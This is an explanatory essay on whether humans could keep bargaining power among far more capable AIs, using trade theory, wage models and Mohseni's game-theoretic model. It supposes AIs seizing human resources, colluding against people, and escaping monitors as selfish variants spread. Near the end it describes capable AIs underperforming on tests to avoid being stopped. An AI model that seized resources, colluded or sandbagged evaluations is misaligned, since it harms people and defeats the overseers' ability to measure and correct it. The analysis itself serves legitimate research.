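# Could humans keep bargaining power among much more capable AI agents?

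## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

A question in AI governance and the economics of advanced AI is whether people could keep bargaining power, and hold a secure place in the world through trade, property or alliances, once machines do nearly everything better than they do. Discussion usually concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever for the AI company OpenAI, uses the word similarly, for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work.

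The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future shaped by one superintelligence unipolar and a future shaped by several multipolar. The hope that humans could bargain applies to the multipolar case, in which many superintelligences with different goals exist side by side. One might run a shipping company, another a national power grid, and a third might pursue a project its makers never intended. There is a "balance of power" among them, meaning that none can impose its will on all the others. Humans still exist and are rich on paper, because they own the land, the houses and most of the shares. But any of the AIs could outproduce them, outwit them in a negotiation and beat them in a fight.

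The hope that humans could keep bargaining power is attractive because the AIs would not have to be kind. Alignment, the degree to which an AI cares about what humans want or need, is hard to produce and verify, and in a world of many AIs someone would have to get it right many times. If trade or law could protect people instead, even an indifferent AI would treat them decently out of self-interest. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, rejects this claim using a game-theoretic model in which bargaining stops protecting humans once they have nothing to bargain with.

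### Why a balance of power might protect its members

The idea comes from the study of relations between states. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others have a reason to ally against it, and an aggressor that expects to meet an alliance has less to gain from attacking. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought this was how small European states got through the years from 1848 to 1914. They could not have defended themselves, and the great powers' jealousy of one another did it for them. (Other historians blamed the same system for the run of crises that ended in the First World War.)

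Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a smaller state in a coalition. Such states often have some influence, so humanity might too, even if most of the AIs did not share its values. They add that if one AI in ten turns out to be aligned, about a tenth of a large population of AIs would be on humanity's side, whereas with a single superintelligence everything would depend on a one-in-ten chance.

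That arithmetic supports spreading the risk of misalignment, but we can learn little from it about what humans could get from AIs that do not care about them. It also assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others', which is doubtful if a few companies train most of the AIs by similar methods. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one, but only tentatively, partly because a long war between AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

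The coalition argument has a different weakness, which grows with the gap in ability. A great power defends a small neighbour mainly because the neighbour's harbours, soldiers or farmland would strengthen whichever rival took them, or because the neighbour adds something to its own side. If human help adds almost nothing to a coalition of superintelligences, no coalition has to offer humans anything in return. And two strong AIs that each worry about the other seizing what humans own can agree to divide it instead of protecting the owners. The small states of Taylor's Europe were also at a disadvantage mostly in size, so a Belgian diplomat could follow a German diplomat's reasoning, whereas people may not be able to follow a superintelligence's.

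### Grounds for hope and for doubt

Optimists usually give one of three reasons why humans could keep bargaining power. First, humans may stay useful, since comparative advantage in trade theory implies that a party worse at everything can still have something worth selling. Second, humans own property and could live as rentiers, people whose income comes from what they own rather than from work, if the AIs accept a law that also covers humans. Third, competition among AIs may help, because if one AI treats someone badly, that person could take their business or allegiance to another.

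There is a reason to doubt each of these hopes. Humans may stop being useful if the AIs learn to do whatever they once needed people for, or build machines that do it. Human property could be expropriated, meaning taken without the owner's consent or fair payment, and a much stronger party might do this easily and perhaps even legally. Rival AIs may reach agreements with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out. He says they could rely on each other's commitments by reasoning about each other's code, which humans cannot do.

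These doubts reinforce each other. An AI that still needs human workers has some reason to leave their savings alone, but it loses that reason once it no longer needs them.

### What a bargain guarantees

The disagreement point is the outcome if bargaining fails, and a party's fallback is what it gets in that outcome. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule, derived from a few axioms such as symmetry and efficiency, for how two parties will share what they can make together. Under this rule, they settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains, where each party's gain is what it gets beyond its fallback.

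Suppose two parties divide 100 units and have fallbacks *a* and *b*. If the party with fallback *a* receives *x*, the product of their gains is (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*). The gains always add up to 100 − *a* − *b*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Maximizing the product therefore gives each party its fallback plus half of what remains.

With fallbacks of 0 and 0, each party gets 50. If one party's fallback is 60 and the other's is still 0, only 40 units remain to bargain over. Each party gets 20 of them, so the split is 80 and 20. The weaker party gets less because the other can more easily walk away, not because of poor negotiating.

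This rule does not refer to what the parties had before they met. Suppose each had been living alone on 30 units, and together they can make 100. Their agreement then depends on what the stronger party can do if talks fail.

| If talks fail | Fallbacks (stronger, weaker) | Agreed split (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes home with its own 30 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| The stronger party destroys the weaker party's 30 | 30, 0 | 65, 35 |
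| The stronger party seizes the weaker party's 30 | 60, 0 | 80, 20 |
| The stronger party seizes the 30 but loses 20 in the fighting | 40, 0 | 70, 30 |

Seizure again produces 80 units for the stronger party and 20 for the weaker, but the weaker party now had 30 before the two met. It accepts 20 because it would otherwise have nothing. Both sides prefer the deal to no deal, and nothing is lost to fighting or waste, but the weaker party would have been better off if they had never met. Mohseni therefore judges a bargain against the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before advanced AI, rather than against the disagreement point. A threat only to destroy does less damage in this example. It is also less credible, because the stronger party would gain nothing by carrying it out, whereas it would gain from seizure.

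The table's last row adds leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to inflict a loss on it. Here the weaker party can inflict a loss of 20 units if the stronger party seizes, and this brings its share back to the 30 it started with. In every row, it also has leverage from being needed, because the stronger party cannot reach 100 without it. If the stronger party could instead seize everything and make the full 100 alone, the weaker party would have to be able to inflict a loss of 60 units to end up with 30. A party that becomes less useful therefore has to become more dangerous to keep the same terms, and it is hard to see how humans would do that against opponents who are getting stronger.

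The figures probably overstate the weaker party's share. Nash's rule assumes that the two parties negotiate equally well. A common generalisation gives more of the surplus to a party with greater bargaining power, which might come from patience, speed or an ability to bind itself in advance. If the stronger party took three quarters of the surplus in the seizure case, the split would be 90 and 10. People in bargaining experiments also don't reliably follow Nash's rule or its rivals, and some settle on whatever division is simplest. The example is therefore a fair guide to which way a split moves when a fallback changes, but not to how large anyone's share would be.

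### Survival, living standards and influence

The claim that humans would "do well" among superintelligences can mean that they would survive, keep their standard of living, or keep influence over what happens. People debating the claim often switch between these meanings, but an argument for one may not support the others.

The 100 units measure only living standards, and a party with a small share can still live well if the total grows. If the two parties could make 10,000 units together, the weaker one would need only 0.3 percent of them to match its earlier 30. Humans in that position could be alive and comfortable but have no say in anything.

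Some AI developers expect roughly this. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes encountering the idea in San Francisco under the name "handover", in which people live on in comfort while AI decides where civilisation goes. A developer at one of the large AI companies told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Many people would also rank survival above influence, but that doesn't mean they would be content with survival and comfort. In a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, reported in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), respondents did not find Silicon Valley's pictures of an AI utopia desirable. The poll is weak evidence about influence in particular, because disliking a whole picture doesn't show which part of it people dislike.

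People could also lose influence without anyone taking it by force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. As AI replaces people in one role after another, these systems stop needing people and may stop serving them. Voting and consumer choice might continue but have less and less effect. In this account, living standards could even rise for a while.

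Influence matters for the other two outcomes because people without it, however comfortable, can do nothing if the terms later get worse. Influence may also be harder to secure than comfort. An AI with limited goals could keep humans well fed while giving up little, but humans can correct the AI only if it accepts correction. Mohseni argues that this takes some alignment even when the AI's goals are limited.

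In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly disagreed about how much influence humans should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping people in charge. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. The dispute was about what people should give up voluntarily, but that choice affects any later bargain because people who hand over a decision also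 lose the power to withhold it.

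## What trade theory promises a less productive party

The hope that humans will stay useful to AIs draws mostly on a result published by the economist David Ricardo in 1817. In Ricardo's example, Portugal has an absolute advantage in both cloth and wine, meaning that it can make them with less labour than England. Both countries still gain by trading because England has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less wine than Portugal does for each bolt it makes. According to Ricardo's law, two parties that differ in this way can both end up with more if each makes more of the good in which it has the comparative advantage and trades for the other.

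The short essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the law of comparative advantage to a human and an AI, with energy as the only resource. The human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is 2,000 times as efficient at hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at videos. But the human has the comparative advantage in videos, because making one means giving up only one hamburger, while the AI gives up four.

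Suppose the human trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human spends 10,000 joules on the video and gets two hamburgers that would otherwise have taken 20,000. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Both would gain at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. Below one, the human would use less energy making the hamburgers, and above four, the AI would use less energy making the video.

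Trade theory also has a standard result that when a small country trades with a huge one, the huge country keeps making both goods and its own production costs set their relative price. If many AIs sell both hamburgers and videos in one large market, the human's video should fetch close to four hamburgers, the top of the range.

### What the human's energy is worth

The AI needs 20 joules to make a video, the same energy it needs to make four hamburgers, so it will never trade more than four hamburgers for the human's video. The human used 10,000 joules to make that video. The AI could have used that energy to make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers.

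| What happens to the human's 10,000 joules | The human gets | The AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| The human makes a hamburger and doesn't trade | 1 hamburger | 0 joules |
| The human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers | 2 hamburgers | 10 joules |
| The human makes a video and gets the AI's highest price | 4 hamburgers | 0 joules |
| The human sells the energy for 1,000 hamburgers | 1,000 hamburgers | 5,000 joules |
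| The AI takes the energy | nothing | 10,000 joules |

A human who owns the energy does far better by selling it than by working with it. Someone who owns none has to buy it, and the AIs would bid up to 2,000 hamburgers for the energy needed to make a video worth four hamburgers. That person can't make a living from videos, even though they still have a comparative advantage in making them.

Trade can benefit both sides even while wages fall below subsistence, the least a person needs to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that the law of comparative advantage is about whether people are better off trading than not trading, and that it is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. Almost anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, so the survival of jobs is little evidence that people can live on what they earn.

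The AI gains most from the outcome in the last row of the table. Suppose the human can make a hundred videos a day and the world will end tomorrow. Trading at two hamburgers per video saves the AI 1,000 joules, while stealing the human's energy gains it a million. If the AI loses only the trade when a theft fails, it should attempt the theft whenever its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. (*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, apparently without counting the lost trade.) The AI will be willing to trade with people who already have some other protection, but the trade itself adds very little protection.

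Countries face a weaker version of this temptation. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Countries are also almost never hundreds of times more efficient than their neighbours at everything.

### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. AI runs on computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment, while human brains and muscles don't use any. Using compute for one job means giving up what it would have earned in another.

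In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor has no other work nearly as valuable, so the human sees the patient.

Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that cheaper and more plentiful AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. Society therefore gives up more and more when it diverts AI to a less valuable job. He adds that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

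The weak point is the assumption that compute is worth more in engineering than in medicine. Each extra unit of compute in engineering will normally add less than the one before, and with enough compute the next unit becomes more valuable in medicine. The human doctor then competes directly with the AI. If the compute for an AI appointment costs $10, and five human appointments are as good as one from the AI, the human can charge about $2 per appointment. So Smith's conclusion depends on compute staying expensive relative to what it can do.

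*Economic impact of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. The world has billions of workers, so the best models could stay scarce for a while. But if the cost of using AI to do jobs falls as fast as it has on the benchmarks, that scarcity wouldn't last long.

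Smith concedes an exception for energy. A shortage of compute limits only AI, but humans need energy too. If energy were the only bottleneck on compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks horses lost their place in a similar way, when land and human care became more valuable in other uses. He also cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

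The hamburger example fits this exception because energy is its only resource. Smith doubts that the real economy will be like that. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. He also expects governments to stop AI from taking the energy people need. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for some limit on data centres, and complained that many readers had mistaken a claim about what was possible for a prediction.

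Both safeguards are weaker if superintelligences have goals of their own. Smith assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he lists AIs owning themselves as a separate worry. Without that assumption, the customers he expects to be rich may not be, and governments would have to restrain parties much more capable than they are.

### What happens to wages when machines can do every job

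The formal economic model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides all human work into tiny tasks that require different amounts of computation for a machine to do. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do steadily more complex ones as technology advances. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest.

While machines can do only some tasks, the rest depend on scarce human labour, and wages exceed what a comparable unit of capital earns. That premium disappears once the share of tasks machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. If the two are equal, the threshold is half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it is ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

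Wages can rise for most of that time. In a version with ten times as much capital as labour, they climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Once machines can do around 83 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent over a short stretch of further automation. Good wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence that they will last.

Long-run wages depend on how many very hard tasks there are. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to the complexity of human work and automation proceeds slowly enough. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain can do only so much computation, machines eventually do everything and wages drop to the return on capital, however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages drop after about three. In another, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks unautomated, and wages collapse but start to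 recover around year nine, as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again. Superintelligence fits the case with a limit much better.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and that the amount of compute grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing energy, moving goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary.

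In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, even if people go on working alongside it. If the AIs left some of that work entirely to humans, the AIs' part would grow along with compute while the humans' part stayed fixed, and the shortage of human work would limit the growth of the whole economy. It would then be worth putting compute into the humans' jobs as well. This is consistent with Ricardo's law, which, as Restrepo notes, never required both sides to specialise completely. A large enough party makes both goods and sets their prices, as the AIs did with hamburgers and videos.

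If all work is bottleneck work, total output in this model approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute that would be needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A worker whose job would take *c* units of compute earns *A* × *c*. Employers won't pay more, because they could buy the compute instead. Competition between them keeps the wage from going lower, because hiring the worker frees *c* units of compute for something else. The same reasoning set the highest price of the human's video at 20 joules.

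So labour's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), falls to zero in Restrepo's model, even though wages don't. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total computing power.

Smith thinks the value of compute rises without limit as abundance grows, whereas in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant, and so do wages. In another version of Restrepo's model, AI does scientific research and technology keeps improving. His equations imply that wages would then grow too, though more slowly than output. Even then, people would get richer while the share of output they could withhold by refusing to work kept shrinking.

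#### If some work stays human

In Restrepo's model, some supplementary work may never be automated, but that doesn't make it well paid. Its wage has to be below the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, or someone would automate it. People keep doing this work because plenty of them are available to do it cheaply.

Korinek and Suh reach a more hopeful result for what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge or lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. This result depends on society keeping the jobs for people, whereas buyers in Restrepo's model are free to switch to machines.

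Korinek and Suh calculate that if a government slowed automation to the pace that makes wages grow fastest, the economy would lose little output at first but would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had. Anyone who could get around the rule would have an enormous incentive to do so. They also mention that leaving cases to human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

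### When land and energy are scarce

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before any automation. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and work as people used to, producing output worth their old wages. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, then in an efficient economy they would already have moved there.

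The argument works if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But the zone also needs farmland and fuel, and the AI economy will be bidding for them. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on Restrepo's chapter, raises this problem and two others. First, a comparison with a world without automation doesn't show that workers gain from going beyond today's partial automation. Second, the owners of AI might gain enough political power that pay no longer follows what workers contribute.

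Fixed resources also make a large difference in Korinek and Suh's model. If the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, and gives it a tenth of total income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its premium after about 25, even though there are always some tasks that only humans can do. In the same scenario without the fixed resource, wages rise forever.

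Barnett shows why with a standard formula for output, *Y* = *AL<sup>a</sup>K<sup>b</sup>W<sup>c</sup>*. Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. AIs that can replace workers count as extra labour. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land stays the same, wages are multiplied by *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>. With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages in half unless technology improves.

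Technology would probably improve, and Barnett thinks it could keep wages high for many years. He doubts this can last forever, since even 1 percent annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years. In the past, starvation put a floor under wages by reducing the number of workers. If AIs can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though the formula alone couldn't produce these estimates.

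Even so, people would not necessarily be poor. The money that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of land, energy and compute. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live better on non-wage income even as wages collapse. Restrepo similarly finds that wages and land rents combined would rise. In that economy, land ownership would matter more to people than who is best at a given task.

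### Ricardo's law and conquest

Yudkowsky centres his objection on land in the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves labour for both even though one country is better at making each. He accepts that arithmetic, but it covers only what people can do with their labour, on the assumption that the workers go on existing. It doesn't show that their labour is worth more to a stronger party than the land they live on or the sunlight they use. Yudkowsky argues that when Europeans reached the Americas, they could gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived there.

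One reply is that Ricardo described voluntary exchange, not conquest. Each country in his example could refuse to trade and keep making its own cloth and wine, and the gains from trade are measured against that alternative. Horses never had the option of refusing. If Portugal had conquered England, the Portuguese ruler would still have had a reason to put the English to work on cloth, because the relative costs would be the same, but the ruler would have decided what the weavers received.

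This is a good defence of Ricardo, but the law of comparative advantage doesn't show that humans would be safe from a much stronger AI. It assumes a disagreement point where each side keeps what it already had if they fail to make a deal. The law can't give humans that security, because it takes it for granted. Yudkowsky's example doesn't settle whether humans would be safe either, because it leaves out the energy needed to take what someone else owns. Stealing 10,000 joules isn't worthwhile if the owner can force the thief to use 20,000.

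### Who would buy human-made services

Another hope is that some work will keep its value because a human does it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the human provider. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that humans are naturally scarce, so automation elsewhere could make their involvement more valuable. Thompson and colleagues, for example, find it hard to see how compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport partly for the human struggle.

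Imas has some experimental support. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Kristof Madarasz found people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good once they learned that some others, chosen at random, wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, the premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product. These results suggest that people value exclusivity and that AI involvement weakens the appeal of exclusivity, but they don't show whether someone would turn down a much better service to get a human one. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a team of superhuman experts available at any hour.

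The larger difficulty is where the buyers get their money. Imagine a town of a thousand people who sell each other haircuts, music lessons and concerts, and buy all their food from AIs. Buying food sends money out of the town, and selling services to each other doesn't bring any back. However much the residents value those services, they will run out of money unless they also sell something to the AIs or receive income from property elsewhere.

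Demand for human-made services can therefore spread wealth among people, such as from a landlord to a violinist, but it doesn't give them anything to offer the AIs. Imas's prediction is about what people buy as they get richer, so it depends on their having an income, as does Smith's $2,000 doctor's appointment.

Some AIs might themselves pay for human performances or human company, perhaps because training on human culture gave them a taste for it. The experiments tested human customers, so they don't show what an AI would pay for. A lasting taste for human company would also be a limited kind of alignment, and trade was supposed to make alignment unnecessary. Even then, the demand might support few people, since an AI that loved live music might need only a few thousand musicians.

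## A model in which bargaining fails the weaker side

Ricardo's law assumes that both sides keep what they own if they don't make a deal. Mohseni drops that assumption and works out when humans would still be at least as well off as they were before AI. That depends on how much the AI needs humans, how much damage they could do to it, and how much it cares about them.

### How the model works

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials available. Whatever one side gets, the other goes without. Human welfare rises with the resources humans hold, but each extra bit adds less than the one before:

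*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>

Here *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and productivity was 1, so their welfare was 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources 20 times as productive for humans, they need a 5 percent share to be as well off as before.

The AI uses its share to make whatever it wants, such as paperclips. Its capability, *κ*, is how much it could make from the whole unit of resources with human help. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of that output it could make without human help. Humans help fully if they receive enough to keep their workforce, institutions and infrastructure going, and otherwise not at all.

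Alignment, *α*, runs from 0 to 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − *α*) times its own output plus *α* times human welfare. An AI with an alignment of 0 gives humans something only if doing so increases its own output.

If bargaining fails, humans lose some of what they had before AI. This can happen without a war, for example if an AI outbids people for land and energy.

### What an indifferent AI would leave

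Suppose an AI with no alignment could make 100 paperclips if it had all the resources and human help. At 90 percent independence, it could take everything and make 90 paperclips alone. If it instead left humans 5 percent of the resources and kept their help, it would make 95, five more than it would make alone. At 97 percent independence, it would make 97 alone, so it would do better to take everything. The two choices are equally good at 95 percent independence.

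Humans who aren't useful to the AI can still have bargaining power if they can do enough damage. A fully independent AI could make 100 paperclips alone and would gain nothing from human help. But if humans could destroy six of them, the AI would end up with 94. It would do better to leave humans 5 percent and make 95 in peace.

| Independence | Largest share worth leaving for human help alone | Output humans must be able to destroy to get more than 5 percent |
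|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | none |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | none |
| 97 percent | 3 percent | more than 2 percent |
| 100 percent | nothing | more than 5 percent |

In general, humans can stay above their baseline only if the share they need is smaller than 1 − *θ* + *γ*, where *γ* is the fraction of the AI's full output that humans could destroy. Mohseni takes *γ* as given and doesn't ask whether humans would carry out a threat that might be suicidal.

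Greater capability doesn't change this comparison. An AI ten times as capable and 90 percent independent would make 900 paperclips alone and 950 with human help, so it has the same reason to leave humans their 5 percent. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking not only how capable AI is but also how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires people.

Capability does affect whether threats work. If humans can still destroy only six paperclips when the AI can make 1,000, the AI gets 994 by taking everything and 950 by leaving them 5 percent. To keep that share, humans would have to become more destructive as fast as the AI became more productive. Even then, the AI would be better off if they didn't exist, so it would always have a reason to disarm them.

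#### A possible deal may not be the actual deal

At 50 percent independence, the AI would gain from any deal that left humans less than half the resources, but it could still offer them less than 5 percent. Suppose a 2 percent share is enough for humans to keep working, and they would lose half their old welfare if talks broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer 2 percent. Human welfare would then be about 0.33, roughly half the baseline, and humans would accept because refusing would leave them slightly worse off. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

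Mohseni illustrates how much this matters with an example in which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. A deal that leaves them that much remains possible until the AI's independence reaches two thirds. But the actual deal leaves them worse off than before when independence is only about 34 percent, because the AI's bargaining power has also grown.

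Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal that would benefit both sides without any alignment was possible in 62 percent of cases, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. In the model, then, being needed is often not enough to reach a deal. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

### How much the AI would have to care

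If an AI is fully independent of humans and has nothing to fear from them, every unit of resources it leaves to them reduces its output. An indifferent AI therefore has no reason to leave them any. The AI will restore humans to their baseline only if it cares about them enough, and we can work out how much it has to care.

Leaving humans the share they need, *x<sub>h</sub>*, costs the AI *κx<sub>h</sub>* of its output and gives humans their baseline welfare, *b*. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if *αb* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx<sub>h</sub>*. Rearranging gives a lower bound on alignment:

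*α* ≥ *κx<sub>h</sub>* / (*κx<sub>h</sub>* + *b*)

If humans need a 5 percent share and the AI has a capability of 10, the AI gives up 0.5 units of output by leaving humans their share, and the bound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.63), or about 0.44. If the AI has a capability of 1,000, it gives up 50 units, and the bound is about 0.99.

The bound holds no matter how the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would need somewhat more alignment, because it could choose the share it liked best instead of accepting one. In that case, the thresholds are about 0.58 and 0.993.

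These numbers depend on the units. Suppose the AI that can make 1,000 paperclips starts counting them in boxes of 100. Its capability is now 10, and the bound drops from 0.99 to 0.44, though the AI hasn't changed. So a required alignment of 0.99 doesn't mean AI developers have to get 99 percent of something right. Mohseni relies only on the result that, for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI's goals are insatiable.

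What the AI cares about also matters. A company might train an AI to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as answers to satisfaction surveys. If real welfare has only half the weight in that measure, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.9 behaves like one with an alignment of about 0.82.

### Who gets paid for being useful

The discussion so far has assumed that humans bargain as one party. If an AI needs technicians and any of ten towns could supply them, each town has a reason to ask for slightly less than the others. In Mohseni's model, this continues until the AI pays the winning town so little that the town is no better off than it would be with no deal. The technicians would gain nothing from the AI's dependence on them, even if that dependence were complete. Only suppliers who can't be undercut keep their leverage, such as a single owner of an essential input or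 a coalition of towns that holds together.

Proposals to control AI through computer chips and data centres could preserve human leverage, but that leverage would belong to whoever controls the chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches 92 percent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 50 percent.

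Much of that contrast comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives them the elite's figures for both, they need no alignment at 50 percent independence. The assumption is plausible, since people whom the AI can easily replace will usually be in a weak bargaining position, but the example doesn't show how large the gap between the two groups would be.

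Competition among AIs can raise humans' share, but not above the value of the help humans provide, which is 1 − *θ*. If several AIs want to work with humans and only one can, they bid against each other until the winner gains nothing by winning, and humans receive that full value. At 90 percent independence, humans could get 10 percent of the resources, or twice what they need. At 97 percent, they could get at most 3 percent, however many AIs were bidding, and at full independence no AI would bid.

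Rival AIs competing for people's business wouldn't necessarily have to treat them well, because competition raises the price of human help only to what the help is worth and can't make it worth more. The AIs also might not compete that hard, because copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, could bargain as a single party.

### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Humans have more leverage today than they would have against superintelligences, so they might try to use it to secure good terms for later. But a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. Scholars of international relations use this commitment problem to explain why a declining state may attack a rising rival that would prefer peace.

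Suppose humans and AI now produce 100 units, of which humans get 30. Humans can stop AI development and keep this arrangement, or let development continue. If it continues, total output will grow to 1,000 units, but the AI will be strong enough to leave humans only 10. Humans therefore stop it. Both sides would prefer a future in which humans get 40 units and the AI gets 960. The AI might sincerely offer those terms today, but once it has grown it will have no reason to give humans more than 10.

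In Mohseni's model, humans become more likely to stop development as the AI's future independence and bargaining power increase. They may stop even when continuing could have benefited both sides. Enough alignment prevents these wasteful stops, because humans can then expect good terms without a promise, but moderate alignment can make them more common. In a worked example, wasteful stops occur in 65 percent of the future situations considered if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. The moderately aligned AI gives humans such good terms at the start that they have more to lose by letting it grow. The wasteful stops disappear only once alignment rises slightly above 0.995.

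A binding commitment would also work, but it would have to hold a party that may later be able to outthink its enforcers, and its terms would also have to be bargained over. Mohseni concludes that people should build such commitments while they can still stop AI development, because any later commitment would reflect the AI's greater strength.

Humans would also need to know when to stop. If they halt any AI that appears too capable, a capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to do badly on tests. Mohseni finds that when hiding ability is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, all the highly capable AIs hide their ability, including the aligned ones. Tests then fail to reveal capability when it matters most, and catching an AI hiding its ability isn't evidence that it is misaligned.

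This analysis treats humanity as a single decision-maker with a single off switch. In reality, a company or country that stops may only let another take the lead, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a general halt. Humans' bargaining position today is therefore probably weaker than in the model.

### When less generous AIs spread

Even if developers make an AI that cares about people, it might not stay common. AIs can be copied and modified, and a version that gives resources away has less left to grow with. Suppose that each variant spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. Generous variants leave humans a share *x<sub>a</sub>*, selfish ones leave nothing, and monitors catch a selfish variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. The selfish variants spread whenever

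*σq* < *x<sub>a</sub>*,

which means that their expected punishment is smaller than the gift they avoid making.

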